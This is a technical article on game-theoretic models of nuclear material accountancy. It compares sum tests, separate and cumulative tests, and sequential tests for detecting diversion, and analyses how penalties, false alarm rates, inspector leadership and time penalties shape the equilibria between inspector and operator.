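Testing each period separately makes detection less likely because each balance must look suspicious without help from the others. Under M*, the adjusted differences rise on average by 1.15, 1.02, 1.00 and 1.62 standard deviations, but each has to clear a threshold of at least 2.1. The sum test pools the differences, which gives a single shift of 2.45 standard deviations against a threshold of 1.645. An inspector running four separate tests already has all the data needed for the sum test, because the plain sum of the differences equals (1 − w₁)X₁ + (1 − w₂)X₂ + (1 − w₃)X₃ + X₄.

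Without Stewart's adjustment, detection is even less likely. If the inspector tests the four ordinary differences separately, each with a false alarm probability of 1.27%, the threshold is 3.9 kg for every period and the chance of detecting M* falls to about 33%, ignoring the correlation between neighbouring differences. Allowing for that correlation adds only about one percentage point. The adjustment helps because it lets early losses accumulate in the later balances.

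Stewart designed the estimate to give the most accurate opening inventory, but Avenhaus and Frick warned that it might not be the best one for detecting missing material. Avenhaus later concluded more generally that the best estimates do not necessarily lead to the best tests.

### More inventories, less detection

If four tests do worse than one, an inspector has to ask how many inventories a year are worth taking. Part II of *Game Theoretical Treatment of Material Accountability Problems* (Avenhaus and Frick, 1974) proved that a single balance for the whole reference period always gives a higher guaranteed detection probability than any number of separately tested balances. The proof needs only one loss pattern that the separate tests detect less often than the single balance would, and the pattern it uses is M*.

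They also calculated a case with realistic plant data. The variance of each inventory was only 0.013 kg², and the variances of the transfers added up to 63.26 kg² for the year, however many periods the inspector divided it into. The standard deviation of a single annual balance was thus just under 8 kg. They considered three combinations of goal quantity and false alarm probability. With their variances, the detection formula gives:

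| Inventories per year | 28 kg, α = 10% | 32 kg, α = 5% | 40 kg, α = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% | over 99% |
| 2 | 96% | 97% | 97% |
| 4 | 89% | 88% | 86% |
| 6 | 82% | 79% | 72% |
| 10 | 71% | 64% | 50% |

Stocktaking errors contribute almost nothing to this decline because the inventories are nearly exact. With ten periods, the diverter takes about a tenth of the total in each, but the standard deviation of a balance falls only to about a third of its annual value, so the loss in each period is harder to detect. The inspector also has to raise each threshold to keep the overall false alarm probability constant. The effect is strongest in the right-hand column, where α is smallest, even though the diverter there wants the most material.

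Avenhaus and Frick proved that the detection probability falls with every added period, but only for exact inventories and transfer errors that are equal in every period. For inventories with a constant error, they proved that it falls to α as the number of periods grows, so that an alarm becomes no more likely for a diverter than for an honest operator. Their calculations suggest that detection falls with every added period in general, but they had no proof.

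Frequent stocktaking is not harmful in itself, because an inspector with ten balances can still add them up and run the sum test, which restores the detection probability to 99%. But the sum test does not show when the loss occurred, and the extra inventories were taken to find that out.

### How soon does the alarm come?

The argument for more frequent inventories is that they allow earlier alarms, because an inspector cannot detect a loss before the balance for its period closes. With one inventory a year, every detection comes at the end of the year. But shorter periods also make an alarm less likely, so the average detection time could rise or fall.

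Let pᵢ be the chance that the i-th balance exceeds its threshold when the diverter carries out the plan. The first alarm comes in period i with probability pᵢ(1 − p₁)···(1 − pᵢ₋₁). These probabilities do not sum to 1, because the diverter may get through the whole reference period without an alarm. The expected detection time is therefore the sum of each i multiplied by its probability, plus a term for the case with no alarm, which must also be assigned a detection time.

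For diversions that set off no alarm, Avenhaus and Frick tried a detection time of n + 1, as if the inspector always found the loss one period after the end. Avenhaus later objected that no natural value exists. The choice considerably affects the average detection time. In the 32 kg case with ten inventories, 36% of diversions set off no alarm. Counting these as detected one period late gives an average of 8.3 months, while counting them as detected a full year late gives 12.2 months.

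The alternative is to average only over the diversions that do set off an alarm. This is the conditional expected detection time:

E(T | alarm) = [1·p₁ + 2·p₂(1 − p₁) + ... + n·pₙ(1 − p₁)···(1 − pₙ₋₁)] / [1 − (1 − p₁)···(1 − pₙ)]

The result is a number of inventory periods, which one divides by n to obtain a fraction of the year. For 32 kg and α = 5% it develops as follows:

| Inventories per year | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
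|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional expected detection time | 12 months | 6.9 months | 5.7 months | 5.5 months | 5.6 months |
| Diversions that set off no alarm | 1% | 3% | 12% | 21% | 36% |

Almost all of the reduction in detection time comes from the first few inventories. Beyond six, detection time lengthens slightly again because the chance of an alarm in each early period has become so small. Avenhaus and Frick found a minimum with both definitions of detection time. With these data, the minimum is at three inventories a year under the n + 1 convention and at about six under the conditional measure.

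Avenhaus prefers the conditional measure because it reflects both the timing of alarms and their probability. It is still a poor guide on its own, because the average excludes undetected diversions. An inspector who moved from four inventories to six would record slightly faster detection, even though the share of undetected diversions would rise from 12% to 21%.

Avenhaus and Frick therefore recommend that the inspectorate first set the lowest detection probability it can accept, then take as many inventories as that allows. For 32 kg at α = 5%, a minimum of 85% would allow four a year but not five. Cost also limits the number, and in 1974 they expected fabrication and reprocessing plants to take no more than two to four inventories a year for safeguards. In 1982 Avenhaus still declined to recommend a number from such curves, because nobody had settled how much detection probability to give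 up for an earlier alarm. The only official statement he could cite, from 1981, was that timeliness never has the same importance in IAEA safeguards as detection sensitivity.

### Testing the running total

In the cumulative test, the inspector adds up all the differences so far after every period and compares the total with a threshold. The last comparison is the sum test, and the earlier ones may catch a loss sooner, so the cumulative test seems to offer both advantages.

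With two periods, the inspector tests Y₁ = Z₁ and then Y₂ = Z₁ + Z₂. The two totals share the opening inventory and the first period's transfers, so they are positively correlated. A diverter who takes M₁ in the first period and the rest of a total M in the second raises the mean of Y₁ by M₁ and the mean of Y₂ by M, however the loss is split. Taking anything in the first period only adds a risk of being caught early, so the diverter's best reply to any pair of thresholds is M₁ = 0.

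If the diverter waits until the second period, the first comparison can produce only false alarms, and any false alarm probability assigned to it leaves less for the second. With two periods, all error variances at 1 kg², a goal quantity of 6 kg and an overall α of 5%, the diverter faces an 86% chance of detection if the inspector gives both comparisons the same false alarm probability, about 2.8% each. The chance rises to 91% if the inspector skips the first comparison and uses the full 5% on the second.

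Avenhaus found that the best α₁ is zero in every special case he examined, which reduces the cumulative test to the sum test. He could not derive this for all parameter values from the formula for the detection probability. However, the saddle point of the static game shows that, for any number of periods, no test with the same α, including the cumulative test, can guarantee a higher detection probability than the sum test, provided M* has no negative entries.

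Avenhaus interprets the first comparison as an attempt to estimate what the diverter has already taken, and so to know what is still to come. The diverter defeats it by leaving nothing to estimate. Avenhaus considers the test useful where the inspector can anticipate the loss pattern. He does not recommend it for more than two periods, because he considers that case analytically intractable and the inspector would have to choose thresholds using arbitrary assumptions about the diverter.

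### Tests without a fixed end

The difficulty with detection time arises because the reference period ends. If testing continues indefinitely, an alarm eventually occurs, and the inspector can compare the average number of periods before an alarm with and without a diversion. If each test has a false alarm probability of 1%, an honest operator waits 100 periods on average for the first false alarm. Avenhaus objects on political grounds that states without nuclear weapons want a statement at fixed dates, such as the end of each year, that nobody has diverted anything, and an open-ended procedure does not naturally provide one.

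Page's test subtracts a fixed allowance from each new difference and adds the result to a running score that never falls below zero. It raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold, so a diverter does best against it by keeping each period's loss below the allowance. The power-one test of Herbert Robbins and his coworkers adds up the differences from every period and compares the total with a limit that rises over time. This favours a diverter who waits many periods before starting.

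In simulations by Pike, Woods and Rose in 1980, reported by Avenhaus, Page's test signalled quickly when a constant loss began late, because it had discarded the early data, while a long run of acceptable values could mask the same loss in the cumulative test. In later comparisons, no test was clearly best for all loss patterns. *Sequential test procedures for near-real-time accountancy*, a study from the German reprocessing industry, compared several tests on a protracted loss at an idealized large plant and discussed how to choose among them without naming a best one. In *Revisiting Statistical Aspects of Nuclear Material Accounting*, Burr and Hamada (2013) compared a once-a-year sum test with more frequent tests, including versions of Page's, over periods of one and two years. They concluded that frequent accounting calls for tests that give results as the data arrive.

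## How many false alarms should the inspector accept?

The solution of the timing game holds for any false alarm probability α, so it gives no reason to prefer 5% to 1%. In medical and biological research, scientists usually set α by convention. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, argue that inspectors cannot do the same, because a false alarm has serious consequences for both the operator and the inspector. To choose α, inspectors have to compare those consequences with the harm of a missed diversion, so the model must include payoffs again.

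### The payoffs

The full game adds a decision that the timing game left out, namely whether the operator diverts at all. There are four possible outcomes:

| | Operator complies | Operator diverts |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm | inspector 0, operator 0 | inspector −1, operator +1 |
| Alarm | inspector −g, operator −h | inspector −k, operator −b |

Avenhaus and Zamir choose the units so that an undetected diversion gives the operator a payoff of 1 and the inspector a payoff of −1. The other four losses are positive. A missed diversion is the worst outcome for the inspector, so k and g are less than 1. Detection hurts a diverter more than a false alarm hurts an honest operator, so h is less than b. The inspector's best outcome is compliance with no false alarm, because even a detected diversion means that safeguards have failed to deter.

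The table omits the cost of inspections, which Avenhaus assumes to be small and settled in advance.

Let β be the chance that a diversion escapes the test. The expected payoffs are then:

| | Operator complies | Operator diverts |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | −hα | (1 + b)β − b |
| Inspector | −gα | −k − (1 − k)β |

The operator chooses a probability of diversion, q, and a loss pattern. The inspector chooses a test, which determines α and, together with the loss pattern, β.

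### Splitting the game in two

Suppose first that α is fixed and the operator diverts. The test and the loss pattern then affect the payoffs only through β. The diverter's payoff rises with β and the inspector's falls, since k is less than 1. Their interests are therefore opposed, and the best test and the best pattern do not depend on b, h, k or g. This is the zero-sum timing game, whose solution is the sum test and the pattern M*. Let β(α) be the probability that the sum test misses a diversion when its false alarm probability is α.

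In the second game, the inspector chooses only α and the operator chooses only q, with β(α) substituted into the payoffs. The claim is that if α* and q* form an equilibrium of this smaller game, then the sum test with α*, together with q* and M*, forms an equilibrium of the full game.

Suppose the inspector switches to any other test, with false alarm probability α′. Against M*, no test with that α′ misses fewer diversions than the sum test, so the inspector would do at least as well by keeping the sum test and changing only α to α′. The second game already rules out a gain from that change. Now suppose the operator switches to another pattern and another q. The sum test detects every pattern with the same total equally often, so the new pattern changes nothing, and the second game rules out a gain from the new q. Neither player can gain by switching, which proves the claim.

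The proof works because a false alarm occurs only when the operator complies, so its probability cannot depend on the loss pattern. If M* has a negative entry, the same argument applies with whatever saddle point replaces it.

### The point at which diversion stops paying

An operator who was certain to comply would give the inspector no reason ever to raise an alarm, and diversion would then be safe. An operator who was certain to divert would lead the inspector to raise an alarm every time, and it would then be better to comply and suffer only h. In equilibrium the operator must therefore sometimes comply and sometimes divert, which requires both choices to have the same expected payoff:

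(1 + b)β(α\*) − b = −hα\*

Solving for β gives

β(α\*) = (b − hα\*) / (1 + b)

This equation has exactly one solution. At α = 0 the inspector never raises an alarm, so β is 1, which is above the right-hand side. At α = 1 the inspector always raises an alarm, so β is 0, which is below it. Between these points β(α) is a convex curve and the right-hand side is a straight line, so they cross only once.

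In the running example, the goal quantity of 6 kg is 2.45 standard deviations of the summed differences, and β(α) = Φ(U(1 − α) − 2.45). Two sets of penalties give:

| | b = 0.25, h = 0.05 | b = 1, h = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm probability α* | 5.5% | 0.7% |
| Alarm threshold for the sum | 3.9 kg | 6.0 kg |
| Detection probability | 80% | 50% |

In the first column, the diverter's loss from detection is a quarter of the gain from success, so the inspector has to detect four diversions in five to remove the incentive. In the second, the loss equals the gain, and detecting half of the diversions is enough.

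The term hα* is small enough here to nearly ignore, so the detection probability is about 1/(1 + b), which does not depend on measurement error. The penalty determines how much detection the inspector needs, and the quality of the measurements determines how many false alarms the inspector must accept to achieve it. For example, with b = 0.25 and h = 0.05, increasing the inventory variance from 1 to 4 kg² raises the equilibrium detection probability only from 80% to about 81%, but raises the false alarm probability from 5.5% to 19%.

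If the measurements contain no information, the inspector can only raise alarms at random. Then β(α) = 1 − α, and the equilibrium condition gives α* = 1/(1 + b − h), or 83% with the first set of penalties.

### How often the operator diverts

The operator's indifference determines α* but not q*. To find q*, one must also use the condition that α* is the inspector's best reply to q*.

Suppose the inspector raises α slightly. The expected cost of false alarms rises in proportion to (1 − q)g. The expected cost of missed diversions falls in proportion to q(1 − k)L, where L is the rate at which β falls as α rises. At the best α the two effects balance, which gives

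q\* = g / (g + (1 − k)L)

For the sum test, a total exactly at the alarm threshold is L times as likely after a diversion as without one. This likelihood ratio is 2.5 in the first case above and 20 in the second. If the inspector loses k = 0.5 from a detected diversion and g = 0.1 from a false alarm, the operator diverts with probability 7.4% in the first case and 1.0% in the second.

Each player's choice thus depends on what the other player stands to lose. The inspector's losses do not enter the equation for α*, so an inspector who is more averse to false alarms runs the same test, but the operator is more likely to divert. If g rises from 0.1 to 0.3 in the first case, α* stays at 5.5%, while the probability of diversion rises from 7.4% to 19%.

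Avenhaus and Zamir found the same effect in a two-period version of the game that adds a small penalty for late detection. When they raised the inspector's loss per alarm from 0.1 to 0.9, the probability of diversion rose from 6% to 84%, while the false alarm probability stayed between 15% and 16%. They explain that the operator takes advantage of the inspector's reluctance to call an alarm.

It is hard to take q* literally, since a state is unlikely to decide at random whether to break a treaty. One can also read q* as the degree of suspicion at which α* is the inspector's best choice. The book chapter *Inspector Leadership* points out that inspected parties behave legally in the vast majority of cases, which fits poorly with an equilibrium in which diversion always has a positive probability.

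### Harsher penalties and laxer tests

A harsher penalty lowers the detection probability at which diversion stops paying, so the inspector can raise the threshold and cause fewer false alarms. Avenhaus and Zamir calculated how far this goes in their two-period game. Measurement was poor, with a standard deviation in each period that equalled the goal quantity, and a false alarm cost each player as much as a justified one. Part of their results is:

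| Penalty b | 0.4 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 6.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm probability | 50% | 16% | 5% | 2% |
| Detection probability | 86% | 54% | 30% | 16% |
| Probability of diversion | 87% | 70% | 54% | 41% |
| Probability of an undetected diversion | 12% | 32% | 38% | 35% |

As the penalty rises, the operator diverts less often, but undetected diversion becomes more frequent up to a penalty of about 2.8. Over that range, the drop in detection outweighs the drop in diversion. Harsher penalties therefore don't reliably reduce undetected diversion if the inspector relaxes the test in response.

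If the penalty rises from 1.2 to 2.8, the inspector would do better to keep the false alarm probability at 16% and the detection probability at 54%. Diversion then has an expected payoff of about −1.05 for the operator, against −0.43 for compliance, so the operator complies. But an inspector who expects compliance has a reason to relax the test, so keeping the benefit requires a way to commit to the stricter test.

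### Announcing the test in advance

Under inspector leadership, the inspector announces the test before the operator decides and then keeps to it. Avenhaus and Krieger trace the idea to von Stackelberg's 1934 work on pricing and to Maschler, who applied it to inspections in 1966. They argue that the role suits an inspectorate because it can credibly commit to a procedure, whereas an operator can hardly announce a plan to break the rules.

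Avenhaus, Okada and Zamir proved in 1991 that, when the inspector leads, the operator behaves legally in the only equilibrium. (The 1994 report by Avenhaus and Zamir describes the operator as announcing the strategy, but this is a slip, since the game it describes is one of inspector leadership.)

If the inspector announces an α below α*, the operator diverts, and the inspector's payoff is −k at best. If α is above α*, the operator complies and the inspector loses only gα. The inspector therefore wants to announce the lowest α that still secures compliance. At α* itself the operator is indifferent, but must comply in equilibrium. If the operator diverted with any positive probability there, the inspector could prevent it by announcing a slightly higher α. An even smaller increase would always be better, so the inspector would have no best announcement and there would be no equilibrium.

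With b = 0.25, h = 0.05 and the same costs for the inspector as before, the announcement raises the inspector's expected payoff from −0.049 to −0.005. The operator's expected payoff stays at −0.003.

The equilibrium test leaves the operator indifferent between diversion and compliance, so it deters only weakly. Avenhaus and Zamir therefore suggest a slightly stricter test. If the inspector in the running example announces a false alarm probability of α = 6% instead of 5.5%, the detection probability rises to 81% and the operator's expected payoff from diversion falls to −0.018. Compliance still yields −0.003, so the operator now strictly prefers it.

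Leadership matters because false alarms make the game non-zero-sum. In a zero-sum game, announcing an optimal mixed strategy neither helps nor hurts the player who announces it. Avenhaus and Krieger add that, when an inspector can miss violations but never raises a false alarm, leadership leaves the equilibrium unchanged except in special cases.

If announcing the test deters diversion, every alarm is a false alarm. At α = 6%, an honest operator sets one off in about one reference period in seventeen, and the inspector has to investigate it as if it might be real. An inspector who dismissed alarms because all earlier ones were false would no longer be running the announced test.

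### Can anyone measure the payoffs?

The early critics objected that nobody can put figures on the payoffs, and this applies directly to a model that fixes α from b and h. An American attempt to apply game theory in practice gave them a good example.

For the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), Siri, Ruderman and Dresher (1978), in *The Application of Game Theory to Nuclear Material Accounting*, developed a model that determines an optimal alarm threshold from accounting data. As Avenhaus reports it, the diverter removes an amount x, the inspector estimates that amount as y, and the diverter receives

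C + p·y + x − r·min(x, y) + w·|x − y|

Here C is the fixed cost of emptying the plant for a special inventory, and p is the cost of searching for each missing kilogram. r is the value of recovering a diverted kilogram, and w is the penalty for each kilogram of error in the estimate. The game is zero-sum, so the inspector loses whatever the diverter gains.

Moglewer (1978), in *The Application of Game Theory for the Interpretation of Inventory Differences (ID)*, described the NRC study behind this work and reported results quite different from those of classical hypothesis testing. Avenhaus considered the model unsuitable for practical use. He objected that the two players' interests conflict only partly, if at all, when there is a false alarm. If the operator removes nothing but the inspector estimates a loss of 4 kg, the formula gives the operator C + 4p + 4w, a positive amount, so the operator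 profits from a false accusation. Avenhaus also objected that the best threshold depended heavily on the payoff values.

The 1979 peer review by C. A. Bennett and others was based mainly on this model, so the reviewers' reservations about immediate practical use concerned a model in which the payoffs mattered a great deal. According to Avenhaus, the reviewers listed two of the Karlsruhe papers but apparently gave them little weight. Lumb, Jaech and colleagues (1979), in *Peek Review of Strategic Analysis of Material Accounting*, summarised the group's conclusion that game theory could complement statistical analysis but not replace it, and that researchers should develop it further. In a later feasibility study for the NRC, *Strategic analysis for safeguards systems*, Cohen, Immerman and colleagues still gave first priority to finding an appropriate payoff function.

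The Karlsruhe answer, the two-step solution, meets the objection only in part, because somebody still has to choose α. Setting α by convention does not avoid the problem either, because every α deters only those operators for whom detection is costly enough. Ignoring the small term hα, an operator complies if b exceeds β/(1 − β). In the running example this gives:

| False alarm probability α | 10% | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
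|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection probability | 88% | 79% | 55% | 26% |
| Smallest penalty b that deters | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.82 | 2.8 |

An inspectorate that adopts a 1% false alarm rate because it is customary is in effect assuming that a state's loss from detection would be at least four-fifths of its gain from a successful diversion. That may well be true, but it is a political judgement, and a stricter limit on false alarms requires assuming a larger loss relative to the gain.

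Used this way, the model requires only a figure that b is unlikely to fall below, and it is safer to guess too low than too high. Suppose b is really 1 and h is 0.2, but the inspector assumes that b is 0.25 and h is 0.05. The operator still complies, but the false alarm probability is about five percentage points higher than necessary. If the true and assumed values are swapped, the inspector chooses a test with a detection probability of 50% when 80% is needed, and diversion has an expected payoff of +0.37. Avenhaus and Krieger accept that in many applications one can estimate payoffs only very roughly. A rough lower limit on b is still useful if the inspector allows a margin for error.

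The objection is harder to answer when one inspectorate deals with many states. For a single state, choosing a required detection probability is equivalent to assuming something about its payoffs. But states differ in what they would gain from a diversion and lose if detected, so a uniform detection probability may deter one state but not another. Avenhaus and Krieger recall that IAEA administrators nevertheless tried to work only with technical quantities of this kind, and that Bennett accused them of seeking "a technical solution of a political problem".

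### What follows an alarm

The model treats an alarm during a diversion as detection, and an alarm without one as a harm to an innocent operator. In practice, an alarm alone does not establish that there was a diversion. Avenhaus describes it as the first action level, which only rejects the hypothesis that nothing is missing. At a second level, the inspector must try to establish whether the operator falsified any data, and further levels may follow before anyone concludes that material was diverted.

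This answers the complaint that an inspectorate could never accuse a state based on a 5% test. It also changes h from the loss caused by a wrongful conviction to the loss caused by an investigation and a period of suspicion. The inspector's loss g changes in the same way.

The models, including Avenhaus and Krieger's, assume that the inspector's follow-up always correctly determines whether an alarm is false. Avenhaus noted in 1982 that no precise procedures existed for this second level of inspection. He also noted that what happens there could influence how both players behave at the first level, but he assumed that it does not.

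Deterrence is weaker if the investigation after an alarm sometimes misses a real diversion. Take the case with b = 1 and h = 0.2, and suppose the investigation uncovers a real diversion only four times in five. When it fails, the diverter keeps the material and suffers only the loss from a false alarm. The diverter then loses 0.64 on average from an alarm, instead of 1. To make diversion unattractive again, the inspector has to increase the chance of an alarm after a diversion from 50% to 61%, which roughly doubles the false alarm probability, from 0.7% to 1.5%.

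## What changes when early detection matters and the diverter can stop?

The sum test is the inspector's best test against a diverter who fixes the loss pattern in advance, as long as the inspector doesn't care when the alarm comes. Neither condition holds at a plant that closes several material balances a year, because an operator who sees a large inventory difference halfway through a diversion may stop, and the IAEA's timeliness goal makes an early alarm more valuable than a late one.

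### Why fixing α no longer removes the payoffs

In 1982 Avenhaus added timeliness to the game with n periods. The diverter still chooses the whole loss pattern in advance, but the inspector now decides after every balance whether to raise an alarm, and an alarm ends the game. As before, the inspector loses 1 and the operator gains 1 if a diversion goes undetected. If it is detected after period i, the inspector loses kᵢ and the operator loses bᵢ. If the inspector prefers early detection, the kᵢ increase with i towards 1.

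When the timing of detection does not affect the payoffs, the two-step solution leaves a zero-sum game over β, the chance that a diversion escapes detection, for any fixed α. Once timing matters, the inspector weights the chance of detection in each period by kᵢ, while the operator weights it by bᵢ. These weights can differ because a one-month delay in detection may matter a great deal to the inspector and not at all to the operator. Their interests are then no longer exactly opposed, and the best test depends on the payoffs even when α is fixed.

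For a known loss pattern, Avenhaus derived a modified Neyman–Pearson test. After each period the inspector calculates the likelihood ratio f₁/f₀ from all the differences so far and raises an alarm if

f₁/f₀ > λ / (1 − kᵢ)

The constant λ keeps the overall false alarm probability at α. Early detection reduces the inspector's loss more, so 1 − kᵢ is larger in early periods and weaker evidence is enough for an alarm.

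The derivation treats each period's decision separately, so it leaves out the value of waiting for another balance. If all the kᵢ are equal, only the overall chance of detection counts, and by the ordinary Neyman–Pearson lemma the best procedure is one test of all the data at the end. The modified rule would still raise alarms early, so it is not optimal in general.

The resulting game also remains unsolved. The diverter has to find the pattern that does best against the rule, but λ depends on that pattern through an equation that sums normal probabilities over all the periods. Avenhaus found no explicit solution even for two periods.

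He made more progress with separate tests of Stewart's adjusted differences. With two periods, the solution then depends on the payoffs only through two ratios. The inspector's ratio, (k₂ − k₁)/(1 − k₂), compares the benefit of detecting a period earlier with that of detecting late instead of never. The operator's ratio is (b₁ − b₂)/(1 + b₂). If the two ratios are equal, the game is zero-sum again and the best thresholds are the same as when timing doesn't matter. Avenhaus reports 1980 calculations by Heidl and Schmidt in which the diverter's best pattern depended strongly on the operator's ratio, but the overall detection probability hardly changed.

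### The two-period game, move by move

Avenhaus and Zamir kept to two periods but let both players react to what they see. They measure all amounts in units of the goal quantity, so M = 1. The game runs as follows:

1. The operator removes an amount m between 0 and 1. An operator who complies chooses m = 0.
2. Both players see the first inventory difference, x₁.
3. The inspector either raises an alarm, which ends the game, or continues.
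4. If there was no alarm, the operator either completes the diversion by removing 1 − m or retreats and removes nothing more.
5. Both players see the second difference, x₂, and the inspector decides whether to raise an alarm.

Only the exact goal quantity is worth taking, so the operator has no reason to remove any other amount in the fourth move. An operator who has taken nothing can also use this move to take the full goal quantity in the second period.

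The payoffs in the version that they solved numerically are:

| Outcome | Inspector | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm in period 1 | −a | −b |
| Diversion completed, alarm in period 2 | −a − dm | −b |
| Diversion completed, no alarm | −1 − dm | +1 |
| Diversion not completed, alarm in period 2 | −a − dm | −b |
| Diversion not completed, no alarm | −dm | 0 |

Here a is the inspector's loss from any alarm, false or justified, and b is the operator's. The new term, dm, is a time penalty: the inspector's loss from letting an amount m stay missing into the second period, even if the second test then detects the diversion. The operator gains nothing from the delay.

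In the general model, an alarm may damage the inspector's reputation less and hurt the operator more when more material is really missing. An incomplete diversion may also harm the inspector.

### Both players use thresholds

Avenhaus and Zamir first proved three theorems about the form equilibrium strategies must take. The theorems hold for the general payoffs, provided that the two differences are negatively correlated, but not so strongly that the static pattern M* would have a negative entry.

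In the second period, the inspector raises an alarm if the difference x₂ exceeds a critical value c₂(x₁). This value falls as the first period's difference, x₁, rises, because an alarm is worthwhile when a completed diversion is likely enough, and a high difference in either period makes one more likely.

The operator also has a threshold for each amount m already taken, retreating if x₁ is above it and completing the diversion if x₁ is below it. A high x₁ makes the inspector's second test stricter and completion riskier. But the threshold rises with m, because an operator who has already taken 90% of the goal quantity needs to hide only the remaining 10%.

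In the first period, the inspector raises an alarm if x₁ exceeds a fixed value c₁. A higher x₁ is evidence that the operator took more, which makes both the time penalty and a completed diversion more likely.

These theorems reduce the number of strategies to search. They do not prove that the general game has an equilibrium.

### The sum test returns when timing is irrelevant

To connect the new game with the static one, Avenhaus and Zamir set d = 0 and removed the operator's option to retreat. The inspector may still raise an alarm after the first period but never does in equilibrium, so c₁ is infinite. In the second period, the inspector applies the sum test, comparing x₁ + x₂ with a constant C. The operator divides the loss according to M*, with half in each period if the two differences are equally accurate.

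The inspector waits because an alarm has the same consequences now or later, and a low second difference might still show that the first was only an error. The weights are equal because of how the diverter would respond to unequal ones. Suppose the inspector compares x₂ + θx₁ with a threshold. If θ were above 1, material taken in the first period would count more, so the diverter would take everything in the second, and the best test against that plan has θ below 1. If θ were below 1, the diverter would take everything in the first period, and the best test would have θ above 1. Only θ = 1 avoids this contradiction, and it is the best choice only against M*.

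Zamir (1991) stated that the two-period game has a unique equilibrium and that it uses the sum test, except when error correlations are extreme. The 1994 analysis identifies another, trivial equilibrium in which the operator always diverts and the inspector always raises an alarm. Under these payoffs, an alarm is equally bad for an honest operator and a diverter, so the operator has no reason to comply if an alarm is certain. The analysis calls this equilibrium open conflict and sets it aside.

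### What a time penalty does

When d is positive, the equations have no closed-form solution, so Avenhaus and Zamir solved them numerically. The table shows their results for a = 0.8, b = 2 and a correlation of −0.6 between the two differences. The last two rows follow from the published thresholds.

| Time penalty d | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-period alarm threshold c₁ | 3.28 | 2.27 | 1.72 |
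| Share of the goal quantity taken in period 1 | 50% | 44% | 32% |
| Weight θ of x₁ in the second test | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| False alarm probability α | 8.0% | 8.5% | 10.6% |
| Chance β that a diversion escapes | 61% | 61% | 60% |
| Probability of diversion q | 61% | 60% | 59% |
| First-period alarm, honest operator | 0.05% | 1.2% | 4.3% |
| First-period alarm, diverter | 0.3% | 3.4% | 8.1% |

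(One passage in their text describes q as the probability of legal behaviour, but the tables add up only if it is the probability of diversion.)

With d = 0.05, the result is almost exactly the static solution. As d rises, the inspector lowers the first threshold, and the diverter responds by shifting more of the loss to the second period. The inspector therefore expects less material to be missing from the first balance and gives x₁ less weight in the second test.

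The inspector still detects few diversions early. Even with d = 0.6, the first test catches only 8% of diversions, about a fifth of all detected, but causes two-fifths of the false alarms. It mainly makes the diverter delay some of the diversion, so that a third of the goal quantity is missing after the first period instead of half.

The high values of β come from poor measurement. The payoffs fit only if each difference has a standard deviation equal to the goal quantity. With a correlation of −0.6, the standard deviation of the sum is √(2 − 1.2), or 0.89, times the goal quantity. The goal quantity is therefore only about 1.1 standard deviations, compared with 2.45 in the four-period running example, and a sum test with α = 5% would detect just 30% of diversions. Avenhaus and Zamir published no results for better measurements, so we cannot tell from their tables whether a time penalty would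 matter as little at a plant that measures more accurately.

They conclude that the time penalty has a significant effect on the strategies but a negligible one on performance. This agrees with the earlier calculations for separate tests, but it is less true elsewhere in their own tables:

| Losses from an alarm | d | Taken in period 1 | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.8, b = 0.4 | 0.05 | 36% | 50% | 14% |
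| a = 0.8, b = 0.4 | 0.6 | 7% | 62% | 11% |
| a = 0.9, b = 1.2 | 0.05 | 45% | 16% | 46% |
| a = 0.9, b = 1.2 | 0.6 | 16% | 25% | 41% |

When the operator has little to fear from an alarm, or an alarm is almost as bad for the inspector as a missed diversion, a high time penalty adds about ten percentage points to the false alarm probability. The diverter also postpones nearly all of the diversion to the second period.

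With b = 1.2 and d = 0.05, raising the inspector's loss from an alarm, a, from 0.1 to 0.9 lowers the first-period threshold from 3.70 to 2.07. The inspector loses more from each alarm but raises alarms more readily after the first balance, because the operator diverts more often.

### Would the diverter ever retreat?

The option to retreat makes the equilibrium harder to find. Avenhaus and Zamir proved that, in equilibrium, the operator cannot always remove the same amount m in the first period, even zero. If the inspector knew m, x₁ would reveal nothing more about the operator's intentions. The operator would then do best with m = 0, since an inspector who knows that the whole goal quantity is still to be taken sets a less strict second threshold. But an inspector who is certain that nothing was taken in the first period gives x₁ little weight, so the operator could gain by taking everything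 in that period.

The operator must therefore randomize the first removal. The authors "strongly conjecture", but do not prove, that the operator randomizes between only two amounts, zero and one positive amount m. They computed their tables for the simplest case, in which the operator either complies throughout or follows one diversion plan.

In this case, they argue, the diverter never retreats. If the diverter were certain to retreat after some value of x₁ and the inspector let the game continue, no diversion could be completed, so a second-period alarm would serve no purpose. But if the inspector were certain not to raise that alarm, the diverter could safely complete the diversion. In equilibrium, the inspector must therefore raise a first-period alarm at every value of x₁ that would make the diverter retreat, which ends the game before the diverter can do so.

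This argument gives an equilibrium condition that the equations behind the tables omit and the published figures violate. For example, when d = 0.6 and the diverter has removed 32% of the goal quantity, x₁ = 1.5 raises no alarm because the threshold is 1.72. Completing the diversion then has about a 50% chance of raising an alarm and an expected payoff of about −0.5, compared with about 20% and −0.4 for retreating. The diverter does better to retreat whenever x₁ lies between about 1.0 and the alarm threshold, which happens in roughly one diversion in six.

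An operator who took nothing in the first period can also gain by diverting in the second. If x₁ is −1, the inspector sees an apparent gain, and the second threshold is high. Taking the whole goal quantity then has an expected payoff of about +0.15, compared with −0.07 for continued compliance. A sufficiently low x₁ always creates such an opportunity, so the simple equilibrium with one diversion plan cannot exist in the full game. An equilibrium there would need the operator to choose among more first removals or randomize again after seeing x₁.

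The tables are therefore best read as the solution for a diverter who faces a time penalty but must commit to a plan in advance. They do not show how much the diverter would gain from being able to stop.

### What the operator gains by watching the balances

The sum test shows the value of the option. With b = 2, no time penalty and the same measurement errors as above, its equilibrium threshold is 1.26. An operator who fixes the plan in advance escapes detection 61% of the time and has an expected payoff of −0.16, the same as for complying. Now suppose the operator takes nothing in the first period, then takes everything in the second, but only if x₁ is zero or negative. Half the time the operator diverts nothing. A diversion that does occur escapes detection 75% of the time, and the operator's overall expected payoff rises to about zero.

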